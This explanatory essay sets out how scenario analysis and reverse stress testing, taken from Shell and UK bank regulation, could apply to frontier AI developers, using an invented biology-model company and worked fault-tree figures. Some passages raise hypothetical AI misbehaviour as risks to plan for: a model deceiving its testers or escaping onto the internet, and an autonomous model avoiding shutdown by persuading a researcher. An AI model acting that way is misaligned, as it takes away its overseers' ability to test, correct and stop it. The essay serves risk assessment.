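# Scenario analysis and reverse stress testing for frontier AI developers

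## What scenario analysis and reverse stress testing are

Scenario analysis and reverse stress testing are techniques for anticipating how an organisation could fail or seriously harm others. In scenario analysis, a team develops several accounts of how events could unfold and examines the risks each creates. In a reverse stress test, the team assumes a defined failure and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. The oil company Shell built its planning around scenarios in the early 1970s, and UK banks have been required to run reverse stress tests since December 2010.

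Some researchers want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to use methods like these. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended scenario analysis and a diagram method for reasoning backward from a risk to its sources. Their recommendations were for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. AI companies already test their models, and scenario analysis and reverse stress testing would also test the companies' plans, safeguards and decision-making.

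### One company, four techniques

Scenario analysis and reverse stress testing are closely related to sensitivity analysis and ordinary stress testing, and an invented example helps distinguish the four. In the example, a company sells access to an AI model with good knowledge of laboratory biology. An automatic filter blocks clearly dangerous requests and holds doubtful ones for a team of reviewers. The team receives 1,500 requests a day and can read 2,000.

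Sensitivity analysis changes one number and holds everything else constant. For example, if doubtful requests double to 3,000 a day, the team falls behind by 1,000 a day, and after ten days a new request waits five days for a reader. This is useful and easy to calculate, but it doesn't explain why the requests doubled or what else the same cause would affect.

Scenario analysis also describes what causes a change. In one scenario, a rival gives away a similar model, the company cuts its price to keep its customers, and thousands of new users arrive whom nobody has vetted. Requests double here too, but the price cut has also shrunk the budget for reviewers, so the company can review fewer requests just as more arrive. In another scenario, a government laboratory becomes the largest customer and asks for a looser filter. The danger is that the company grants the exemption and later extends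 it to customers who should not have it.

A stress test checks whether an organisation or safeguard holds up under a specified severe scenario. An AI company might specify a launch week in which requests triple while a faulty update lets half of the dangerous ones past the filter. It would also set a pass mark in advance, for example that someone with the authority to switch off the biology features does so within 24 hours. The resulting pass or fail applies only to that scenario.

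A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backward to what could have caused it. The failure might be that a customer spent a month getting the model's help with a pathogen and nobody at the company stopped him. The filter may have missed the requests. Or the filter may have caught them and a reviewer raised the alarm on the third day, but the alarm went to a sales manager who stood to lose his largest account by acting on it. Or the reviewers may have reported their backlog for weeks to a committee that had no power to pause sales. The last two are examples of governance breakdown, which is a failure in how a company decides, escalates, oversees or enforces, rather than a technical fault. A stress test of the filter would probably have missed both, because whoever wrote the scenario was thinking about the filter.

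Working backward from a failure identifies only the paths that participants can think of, and it doesn't show which of those paths they should worry about.

Usage varies, so it helps to check what these terms mean in a bank's documents. In a statement for banks, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2013) used "stress testing" to mean shifting the values of individual parameters, which is the sensitivity analysis in the example. When the UK's financial regulator first proposed the reverse stress test, The Actuarial Profession's *Response to CP08/24* called the name "somewhat misleading".

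### Scenarios at Shell

The management magazine strategy+business traces scenario writing to Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation who in the late 1940s told brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Shell's planners knew Kahn's later work and adapted it to oil. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives the fullest account of how they did it. Wack ran the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981.

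Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and assumed business as usual. Studies that looked further ahead then suggested that oil would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market, which made that assumption look dangerous. Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried four scenarios that combined plentiful or scarce natural gas with a French oil regime that either stayed restrictive or was liberalised. They were of little use because, he wrote, they led only to obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. A later set for Shell's top management covered a wide range of internally consistent futures, but the managers could not act on it either.

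Separating the uncertain from the "predetermined" helped the planners. Wack used "predetermined" for events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the towns downstream will see the effects within days. The planners studied oil producers in the same way, one country at a time. In every scenario, Iran's reserves fell rapidly relative to its production, so they concluded that Iran would stop trying to pump more and start trying to charge more, which is something a manager can plan around. Wack had no patience with scenarios that merely put the price of oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. By his standard, much of what companies call scenario analysis is just sensitivity analysis with a narrative added.

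Shell recommended the method throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis that established its reputation. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) credit the scenarios with anticipating that price shock and the fall in oil prices of the mid-1980s, but concede that they underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism. Two of the three worked for Shell at the time, as Wack had earlier. Successes recalled mostly by insiders are weak evidence that scenarios improve decisions, though they do show that a large company took scenarios seriously for thirty years.

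### Stress tests and the UK rule

Stress testing comes from banking, where it usually checks whether a bank has enough capital to survive bad times. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, required banks that used their own credit risk models to show that they could meet their capital requirements in a once-in-25-years recession (Brough, 2008, *Stress testing*). In January 2009, during the financial crisis, the FSA also set a pass mark, telling UK banks that it expected their core capital to stay at or above 4% of risk-weighted assets after a stress that it had defined (MPA, *FSA will not publish results of bank stress tests*).

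Reverse stress testing predates the financial crisis. According to Brough, a 2005 FSA discussion paper listed it as a third kind of test, alongside replays of historical stresses and tests of severe but unlikely risks. It became a requirement because of the crisis. *FSA plans reverse stress tests* reports on the regulator's consultation, in which the FSA judged that stress testing at UK firms was too weak to prevent another Northern Rock, the mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007. Managers also had a reason to avoid testing the worst cases. According to the FSA in the same report, they felt that they could handle moderate trouble themselves and that public authorities would step in when things got really bad.

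The FSA published its final rules in December 2009. The legal instrument, FSA (2009), brought the reverse stress testing part into force on 14 December 2010, though larger investment firms had until 28 March 2011. The rule, which survives in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010), requires a firm to run stress tests and scenario analyses "that test its business plan to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the firm is prepared to accept, it must act to prevent or reduce that risk. A fuller text of the chapter, the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing*, adds that senior management or the governing body must review and approve the design and results at least once a year.

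Failure, for the purposes of the rule, arrives when the market loses confidence in the firm and it can no longer do business. That may happen well before the money runs out. The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, shows what the regulator wanted in practice:

- A firm could start from a cause (it holds too much of one risky asset), a consequence (nobody will trade with it) or an impact (its revenue dries up), and build the rest of the scenario from there.
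- A scenario counted only if the firm still failed after its managers had done everything currently open to them.
- Firms could rank the scenarios by likelihood and did not have to put a probability on each.
- Fast failures counted as well as slow ones, for example the discovery of a large internal fraud. So did failure through excessive caution, where a firm takes too little risk and loses out to its competitors.

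The FSA also said that it would not use the results to raise a firm's capital requirement directly. It wanted firms to find and fix the weak points in their business models. The UK has since abolished the FSA, but the duty remains. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) repeats it in almost the same words, and the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023) describes the exercise as a tool for making a firm more aware of its vulnerabilities.

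When AI developers use the technique, both the starting point and the remedies differ from a bank's. The UK rule requires a firm to identify what would destroy it, but an AI developer could contribute to a catastrophe for other people while its own business thrived, so its test has to start from a different failure. A bank that does badly in an ordinary stress test can raise capital or cut its dividend. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions, have no equivalent of capital. They prove that detection and clean-up cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and they wrote it with financial stability in mind, so it applies to an AI developer only where that assumption holds.

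### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level rises over time, so a company that doesn't keep improving its models can stop being a frontier developer.

Many of these companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The first such policies appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Most of the twelve policies are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical one is the ability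 to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Each threshold should have a risk model behind it, which describes the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, with or without probabilities. METR and several of the companies call this a threat model.

A framework specifies what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, but people have to carry it out. The three lines model, long familiar in banks, is a common way to divide that work. The first line is the people who run the business and take the risks. In the invented company, these are the engineers who build the filter and the managers who sell access. The second line oversees the first. Its risk team would set the limit on the review backlog and challenge the sales department when the backlog passed it. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two do their jobs. An auditor would ask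 for proof that the risk team had ever enforced its limit, rather than read customers' requests.

### Testing a model and testing a company

Several practices with similar names examine something different. A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, Koessler and Schuett recount that OpenAI and Anthropic gave an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, access to GPT-4 and Claude before release so that it could check whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. In an alignment stress test, testers try to refute the claim that a model pursues the goals its developers intended, or to show that the methods supporting it fail. They may train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the usual checks find it. They may also test a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated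 use in a stated setting.

Red teaming is harder to classify because the term covers tests of both organisations and models. In information security, a red team thinks like an attacker to test an organisation's defences, so it tests the organisation, but only its security. AI companies also use the term for attempts to get harmful outputs from a model. Koessler and Schuett think "boundary or stress testing" would suit that work better, though this would give "stress test" another meaning.

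The difference matters because a company can evaluate its model well and still fail. An evaluation may show on a Friday evening that a model has crossed a capability threshold, with the launch set for Monday. Evaluating the model can't show whether the result will reach someone who can call off the launch, or whether that person will do so, because both depend on the company. Two kinds of exercise test this more directly. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through a simulated crisis as new information comes in. In a live drill, staff carry out the response, for example by withdrawing a model. A reverse stress test can give the organisers of either exercise a crisis worth rehearsing.

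Whether scenario analysis and reverse stress testing would make an AI developer safer depends on four practical questions. The first is who runs the analysis. Brough reports that when the FSA reviewed stress testing across firms in 2006, it found the most effective practice where senior managers were closely engaged. But those managers may be part of the failure that a reverse stress test should find, so the second question is whether the analysis covers failures within the company as well as model failures and attacks. The third is what the results can change, especially whether they can delay the training or release of a model. The fourth is how much of this AI developers already do, which outsiders have to piece together largely from what the companies choose to publish.

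## What reviews of risk assessment techniques recommend to AI developers

Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries to find which would suit companies trying to build AGI. Scenario analysis is one of the ten they selected. Reverse stress testing is not on their list, and the way they chose the techniques may help explain why.

### Ten techniques out of more than a hundred

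They began with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques. They then searched guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and consulted risk management experts. The pool grew to more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones. They left out methods designed specifically for AI, such as model evaluations, and methods from information security, such as red teaming.

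They used four criteria to cut the pool down:

- A technique had to work for harm to society as well as harm to the company. Business impact analysis, which helps a firm plan for disruption to its own critical processes, failed this test.
- It had to take rare, extreme events seriously. Value at risk, an estimate of how much an investor could lose under normal market conditions, does not.
- They dropped techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at an AI company that could lead to catastrophe if somebody got it wrong.
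- They dropped many techniques that engineers developed for hardware, because they expected hardware failures to matter much less.

They would reconsider the techniques for routine work if employees began overseeing a dangerous AI system or its use. The reviewers at the invented biology company, who read 1,500 doubtful requests a day, already do this, so a developer that relies on such reviewers has reason to reconsider the discarded techniques.

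Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett prioritized those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and clarify how the future might develop. They also preferred qualitative techniques, since there is no data from which to calculate the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. They selected ten techniques and graded each on a three-level scale.

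| Technique | What it does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories, which can expose gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects experts' forecasts anonymously over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by how severe and how likely they are | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and examines each for risks | Recommended |
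| Fishbone method | Works back from a risk to its causes in a diagram | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Shows how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Maps the causes and consequences of one event, with the safeguards on each side | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Works back from an accident to the ways that controls could fail to prevent it | Encouraged |
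| Checklists | Give staff standard questions for frequent decisions | Encouraged |

The grades seem to reflect effort as well as usefulness. Cross-impact analysis can take several months, and Koessler and Schuett advise companies to try bow tie analysis before system-theoretic analysis. They did not try any of the ten techniques at an AI company, so the grades are their judgements of what would fit.

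Scenario analysis has a lower grade than risk matrices, but a matrix can't replace it, because a matrix only ranks risks that somebody has already identified. Koessler and Schuett also suggest a version of the matrix for cases where nobody can estimate likelihood. The company instead scores its vulnerability, mainly by asking whether it has safeguards against the risk and how well they work, which is close to the question in a stress test.

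Some evidence supports the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a question separately and give their reasons, the organisers circulate the answers without names, and the experts revise, usually over two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts of known quantities, this is usually more accurate than averaging individual judgements or holding an ordinary discussion. For long-term forecasts, Koessler and Schuett found only one study, in which experts looked 30 years ahead at the mental health profession in the United States and judged correctly whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. A single study of the mental health profession is weak evidence of how well experts can forecast AI.

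### Scenario analysis step by step

In scenario analysis, a company first chooses an issue, such as how competitive its market will be in two years. It then picks a few driving forces, the events or trends that will most shape the outcome. For the AI market, Koessler and Schuett suggest the number of competitors, their business models, the release of models for anyone to download, and regulation. For AI progress, they suggest technical breakthroughs, such as an end to hallucinations, and for geopolitics, the relationship between the United States and China.

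Next, the company combines the driving forces in every consistent way. It can draw an event tree, which lists events in order and branches on whether each one happens. Or it can take the two most important forces, give each two possible values, and fill in a grid of four scenarios. The company then writes a story about how each scenario could come about. In the same workshop or a later one, the group goes through the stories and asks what risks each scenario creates or makes worse. Finally, it discusses strategies and emergency plans, a step that Koessler and Schuett count as treating risk rather than assessing it.

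Their sample grid comes from a handbook on scenario methods and is almost the same as the natural gas grid that Wack tried at Shell's French company and found to be of little use. A company can easily fill in a grid without learning anything.

The biology company can illustrate both the method and the danger. Suppose its managers look one year ahead and choose two driving forces: whether a rival gives away a similar model, and whether the government starts to require approval before release.

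| | No approval required | Approval required |
|---|---|---|
| No rival gives away a similar model | Sole supplier | Long wait |
| A rival gives away a similar model | Price war | Squeeze |

Because the company is the only supplier, it sells so well that its sales department promises customers the next model before testing is finished. The risk is that the company will choose the launch date based on the contract rather than the test results. To prevent this, the company could forbid contracts that name a release date for an untested model.

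In the long wait scenario, approval takes five months. Meanwhile, staff use the finished model without the filter, because the engineers built the filter for customers. An employee could misuse the model, or an intruder could steal it. The company could extend the filter and its logs to staff before applying for approval.

In the price war scenario, the price cut doubles requests to 3,000 a day and reduces the team's capacity from 2,000 to 1,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 a day. Someone will also argue that the filter is pointless now that the free model answers the same questions. The company could decide in advance what evidence would justify loosening the filter, and keep price cuts from reducing the reviewers' budget.

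In one scenario, customers leave for a free model while the company waits for approval to release its new model. A manager proposes releasing the new model as a series of small updates, each too minor to need approval. To prevent this, the company could give someone outside the product team the power to decide what counts as a new model.

This leaves the managers with four plans for four futures and no idea which to start first. Wack's experience suggests looking, as he did, for what is already certain in every scenario. Suppose the company's next model is already in training and will know more biology than the engineers designed the filter to handle. That is true whatever the rival and the government do, so rebuilding the filter is worth starting today.

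Most of the risks in these stories come from how the company makes decisions, but the method doesn't direct participants to consider that. Engineers who filled in the same grid might have written four stories about the filter. Koessler and Schuett concede more generally that scenario analysis gives no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces, and that it depends largely on what the participants know. They also concede that little evidence shows that scenarios made this way come true, and warn companies not to treat them as predictions.

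A scenario can be useful without coming true, so that second concession is less serious than it seems. It matters more whether companies that use scenarios make better decisions, and Koessler and Schuett cite no study of that. They do point out that a company has a warning if events keep unfolding as a dangerous scenario described.

### Starting from an emergency

Koessler and Schuett also describe a version for emergencies. A group first lists worst cases, such as that someone leaks the model, tests reveal that it has high situational awareness, or it "escapes" onto the internet. Situational awareness means that a model knows facts about its own position, such as whether it is being tested. The group then considers what each event would lead to. For example, people could use a leaked model for all kinds of harmful purposes, and a model with high situational awareness may be more likely to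 deceive the people testing it. Finally, the group writes an emergency plan.

This exercise starts from a failure, the leak of a model, and works forward to the damage. A reverse stress test would start from the same leak and work backward to how it happened. A company needs both, because a plan for coping with a leak doesn't help prevent one.

The emergency version is also easier to connect to a decision. Koessler and Schuett think scenario analysis generally works best as background, and that other techniques should inform particular choices, such as whether to deploy a model. They add that no technique is very useful unless its results affect what the company does.

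### Too many futures

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, gives scenarios a bigger role than Koessler and Schuett do because it trusts forecasts less. It writes for AI governance researchers and strategists rather than for companies. It bases its case partly on a 2019 forecasting tournament about AI progress, in which forecasts on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. An analysis of different AI questions found that Metaculus did better, but also concluded that AI questions are unusually hard to forecast. In a later tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong track records debated extinction risk for months, but their views did not converge.

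Convergence Analysis therefore proposes evaluating each strategy across several plausible futures instead of relying on one. Forecasting is still needed when a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, because somebody has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

Scenario analysis is difficult because a few parameters can produce many combinations. Convergence Analysis builds a three-by-three grid from how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. It estimates that people can reason through scenarios by hand with at most about four to six such parameters. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different kinds of AI development, chose parameters that combine into 486 scenarios. They mostly examined each parameter separately, which kept the work manageable, but they could miss what happens when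 two changes coincide, as the extra requests and the smaller team do in the price war.

Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters with a total of 47 possible values, which can be combined into 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the answers to four clusters. Convergence Analysis points out that the resulting four scenarios can be only as accurate as the experts' predictions. The method is meant to reduce dependence on forecasts, but here forecasts determined which futures received attention.

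Convergence Analysis also suggests starting with an account of how the world avoids catastrophe, which it calls a "theory of victory". It thinks such accounts may be more useful for judging strategies than accounts of catastrophe, because planning to reach one outcome is more straightforward than planning to avoid many. That may be true for someone choosing a national policy, but a company also needs to know how its own filters and committees could fail, which a theory of victory won't show.

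### Connecting scenarios to limits on risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, proposes that developers break each scenario into measurable steps, from what a model can do or tends to do through to harm in the world. One step might be that a model helps a criminal group find weaknesses in software. Developers would then concentrate on the scenarios that are most severe and most probable.

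The scenarios help define a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would eventually like developers to express this tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. Until that is feasible, they would accept a scenario with a probability attached, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

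The developer then turns the tolerance into thresholds it can check. A key risk indicator measures a source of danger, usually a model's capability, and a key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. In a fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength determine the third, so a company that knows the first two can work out how good its safeguards have to be.

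The calculation depends on how each step of the scenario affects the next, and Campos and colleagues would ask experts to estimate these effects, for instance in a Delphi survey. The experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise the probability that a criminal group gets malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. That task could then become part of the test. The result would be more useful than a general benchmark score because it would relate to a specific step toward a particular harm.

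Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack a detailed understanding of how AI could cause harm in the real world, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk within the tolerance. They also wrote in February 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set such a tolerance.

They do have a good argument for starting early. A company can do most of this work before the final training run, which leaves time to build safeguards and avoids doing the analysis under the pressure of a launch date. Koessler and Schuett also want risk assessment before training. In a survey they cite, 94% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed.

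The two proposals differ over event trees and fault trees. An event tree traces an initial event forward to its possible consequences, and a fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. Campos and colleagues recommend combining them, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. Koessler and Schuett rejected both as techniques in their own right, because trees reduce the causes of a catastrophe to yes-or-no events in a straight chain. That objection holds for the price war, where the backlog, the budget and the argument for loosening the filter all affect one another. But estimating a probability requires a definite sequence of steps, which trees provide, so a developer that wants numbers will have to accept some of that simplification.

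### What remains unsolved

A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) listed unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. The review, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes no solutions by design, and its 29 authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Reviews of risk assessment techniques describe scenario analysis as a way to identify consequences by reasoning forward. In the short term it can extend past trends, and in the long term it relies on imaginary but credible stories. AI developers often assess a model early in its life, but much of the harm may appear only after other companies have built it into their products. Participants in a developer's workshop can't easily imagine products that don't exist yet. Records of past incidents help only a little, because many databases depend on voluntary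 reports and may collect the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and are less systematic about how people gain access to it and what other systems it connects to. A capability test would not reveal any of the four scenarios for the biology company, because the model is equally capable in each. They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

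To judge whether a company would survive a scenario, its analysts also need to know how well its safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on this as severely limited because many safeguards are new. An analyst who writes that the filter would catch 90% of dangerous requests during the price war may have no good basis for the figure.

Ziosi and colleagues review Robust Decision Making, a technique planners use for climate and disaster risk. It starts with the available options and tests each of them across many plausible futures against several measures of success, so planners don't have to decide which future is most likely. The biology company might compare a full launch, a launch to vetted laboratories only, and a six-month delay in all four scenarios, and look for the option that does tolerably well in each. This would bring scenario analysis much closer to an actual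 decision. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the suitability of such techniques for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Who proposes reverse stress testing

Koessler and Schuett's appendix lists 35 techniques that they rejected, with reasons for each, but includes neither stress testing nor reverse stress testing. Together with the ten selected techniques, these make up only 45 of the more than 100 in the pool. Koessler and Schuett may therefore have come across reverse stress testing without listing it, particularly since finance was one of the industries they searched. If so, the banking version might have failed their first criterion because it covers only harm to the firm.

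Campos and colleagues don't use the term "reverse stress testing", and neither do Ziosi and colleagues in their treatment of how to identify and analyse risks. As of October 2026, no published proposal appears to recommend the technique by name to frontier AI developers. The closest is Nagaraj and Lee's work on financial stability, which names the technique but applies it to institutions that hand a decision over to an AI model. They argue that working backward matters most when an analyst can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, and that this is usually the case with AI agents. Their argument is at least as strong for the companies that build the agents.

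*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from bank supervision to frontier AI, uses "stress-testing" to mean experts' testing of a model rather than of the company developing it. It proposes measuring this testing in hours, weighted by each tester's independence and access. Under its placeholder weights, 100 hours of testing by a fully independent expert count as 100 with complete access to the model and 20 with access only to its answers.

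The fishbone method, fault trees and system-theoretic process analysis, all among the recommended techniques, start from a bad outcome and work back, as a reverse stress test does. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026), a paper on bank lending, describes reverse stress testing as ranging from narrative analysis to full mathematical models, so a discussion around a diagram could qualify. But a fishbone diagram of a leaked model lists causes without showing which combinations of them would still produce the leak after everyone at the company had responded as planned. The FSA expected banks to find those combinations.

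## How a reverse stress test of an AI developer would work

To find such combinations, a team first has to know which safeguards stood between the company and the failure. No standard procedure for AI developers appears to exist, but the UK banking rule and the tools of safety engineering together suggest six steps:

1. State the failure precisely enough that everyone would agree on whether it had happened.
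2. List the barriers that should have stopped it.
3. Find the combinations of barrier failures that are enough to cause it.
4. Look for causes that would defeat several barriers at once.
5. Judge how plausible each combination is.
6. Decide what to change.

The hypothetical biology company can apply these steps to a failure from its own business, in which a customer spent a month getting the model's help with a pathogen and nobody stopped him. "The model contributes to a disaster" would be too vague to trace back to its causes, and "the filter misses a request" would leave out everything that should have happened after the miss.

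Suppose the company has four barriers against this customer, and any one of them could stop him without help from the others:

- **Testing.** Before launch, testers look for dangerous knowledge of biology, and the company holds back a model that has it.
- **Monitoring.** The filter picks out doubtful requests, and the reviewers who read them can suspend an account themselves.
- **Escalation.** Any employee who is worried about a customer can go to a safety officer, who can close the account.
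- **Shut-off.** If doubtful requests rise past a set limit, a duty manager turns off the biology features for everyone, even if nobody yet knows who is behind the requests.

### Finding causes with a fishbone diagram

The team now needs to know how each barrier could fail. A fishbone diagram is a simple way to start, and Koessler and Schuett explain how to draw one. The team writes the failure at the head of the fish and draws the main categories of causes as bones off the spine. One common set of categories is machinery, manpower, milieu, methods, management and money. For each category, the team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the failure is a burst tyre. One cause under machinery is that the tyres don't match, because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

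Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies draw these diagrams before they train or evaluate a model. A team might investigate how an autonomous model could avoid a shutdown during a test. One bone would cover the model's dangerous abilities. Another would cover the researchers, since the model might talk one of them out of shutting it down. A third would cover the evaluation process, which might leave the model unwatched between researchers' shifts. In an older version of the method, the bones are the steps of making a product, in order. That version suits the biology company because testing comes before launch and the other barriers come after it.

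Drawing the diagram takes little time and is less likely than plain brainstorming to miss a cause. But the results depend heavily on the categories. If the biology company's engineers label the bones "model", "filter" and "attacker", they will miss any causes in management. Koessler and Schuett also warn that the method leaves out causes that reinforce one another, and that people who have already thought hard about a problem may learn nothing new by asking "why?" again.

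### Finding combinations with a fault tree

A fault tree shows how causes combine to produce a failure, which a fishbone diagram does not. It starts from the failure, which engineers call the top event, and connects it to its causes through gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while an OR gate requires only one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined these to estimate the probability of the catastrophe.

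The biology company's four barriers sit under an AND gate, because the customer succeeds only if all four fail. Each barrier then has an OR gate of its own, because it can fail in more than one way. Suppose the team finds two causes for each:

| Barrier | A cause specific to this barrier | What launch pressure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers leave out the laboratory methods that the customer later asks about | Managers cut the tests short to keep the launch date |
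| Monitoring | The customer words his requests as routine work | Managers lend the reviewers to the launch team |
| Escalation | A worried support engineer doesn't know whom to tell | The safety officer puts off new cases until after the launch |
| Shut-off | The company set the limit too high | The duty manager won't turn off a feature in launch week |

A cut set is any set of causes that is enough to bring about the top event. It is minimal if the remaining causes would no longer be enough once the team took any one of them away. Call the specific causes T, M, E and S, and launch pressure P. The customer succeeds if

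(T or P) and (M or P) and (E or P) and (S or P),

which simplifies to

P, or (T and M and E and S).

So there are two minimal cut sets. One contains all four specific causes, which is what the managers would expect of a company with four barriers. The other contains only launch pressure. Launch pressure and a badly set limit together would also be enough, but that set isn't minimal, because launch pressure is enough on its own.

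The choice of gate matters as much as the causes. Suppose the reviewers can't suspend an account and have to tell the safety officer, who has to ask the duty manager to act. A failure anywhere in that chain lets the customer carry on, so monitoring, escalation and shut-off belong under an OR gate. That leaves two barriers, the testing and the chain, although the managers may still count four.

### One cause behind four failures

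The tree overstates the effect of launch pressure, which makes each barrier more likely to fail but not certain to fail. A yes-or-no tree can't represent that difference, so the following example uses probabilities. All its figures are invented.

Each time a customer like this one tries, testing has a 0.2 chance of having failed. Monitoring fails with probability 0.1, escalation with probability 0.1 and shut-off with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all four happen together is

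0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

Now suppose that launch pressure is present 5% of the time and raises each of those probabilities to 0.5. The failures are still independent of one another given the pressure.

| | Share of the time | Chance that all four fail | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch pressure | 0.95 | 0.0004 | 0.00038 |
| Launch pressure | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.003125 |
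| Total | 1 | | about 0.0035 |

The total is about 1 in 285, nearly nine times the first estimate. Almost 90% of it comes from the 5% of the time when the company is under pressure.

A forward test of each barrier would miss this. If the company tests its barriers on ordinary days, it will measure failure rates of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which are correct for those days and multiply to 1 in 2,500. Testing all year round, including launch weeks, barely helps. The measured failure rate rises from 10% to 12% for monitoring and from 20% to 21.5% for testing, which nobody would find alarming. Multiplying the year-round averages gives about 1 in 1,500, so the company would still underestimate its risk by a factor of five. The danger comes from the barriers failing at the same time, which can't be seen in the record of any single barrier.

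A stress test that tested all four barriers under the same launch week could find the problem, but only if somebody already suspected launches. A team working backward doesn't need to suspect them in advance, because it will write "launch" in four rows of its table.

The result depends on the figures, which are invented here, and real ones would be much harder to find. If pressure raised each probability only to 0.3, the total would be about 1 in 1,270, and pressure would account for about half of it. That would still be a lot for something present 5% of the time, but a company might reasonably put other problems first.

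Technology can be a common cause too. Nagaraj and Lee model a group of AI agents built on the same underlying model, again with only illustrative parameters. They show that adding more agents never removes all of the risk, because a fault in the shared model affects every agent. An AI developer's own safeguards could have this problem. If the biology company uses one model to write its tests, run its filter and summarise cases for the safety officer, anything that model fails to recognise as dangerous could get past all three barriers. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents that defer to one another more under stress start to fail together even without a shared fault. Employees who each assume that a colleague has already checked would create much the same problem.

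### From a list of causes to a change

This can produce a long list of causes and no decision, because the list grows quickly. If each of the biology company's barriers had four specific causes instead of one, the tree would have 256 minimal cut sets with four causes each, and no management team will discuss that many combinations.

But the 257th minimal cut set is launch pressure alone, and sorting by size puts it at the top. Size is only a first filter, since a single cause may be so unlikely that a combination of four common ones is the bigger worry. After sorting, the company can check whether any of the causes have already occurred. If managers cut the tests short at the last launch and the safety officer let cases wait, half of the launch-pressure column has happened, and the company escaped harm only because no such customer turned up. Like a UK bank, the company could then rank the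 combinations without putting a probability on each.

Rough figures also help a company choose between remedies. With the invented numbers, the options compare as follows:

| Change | Chance that all four original barriers fail and the customer succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 285 |
| Halve the failure rate of testing on ordinary days | 1 in 302 |
| Halve the time spent under launch pressure | 1 in 512 |
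| Protect the shut-off, so that it fails with probability 0.2 even under pressure | 1 in 613 |
| Add a fifth barrier, which fails with probability 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.5 under pressure | 1 in 625 |
| Protect both escalation and the shut-off from launch pressure | 1 in 1,587 |

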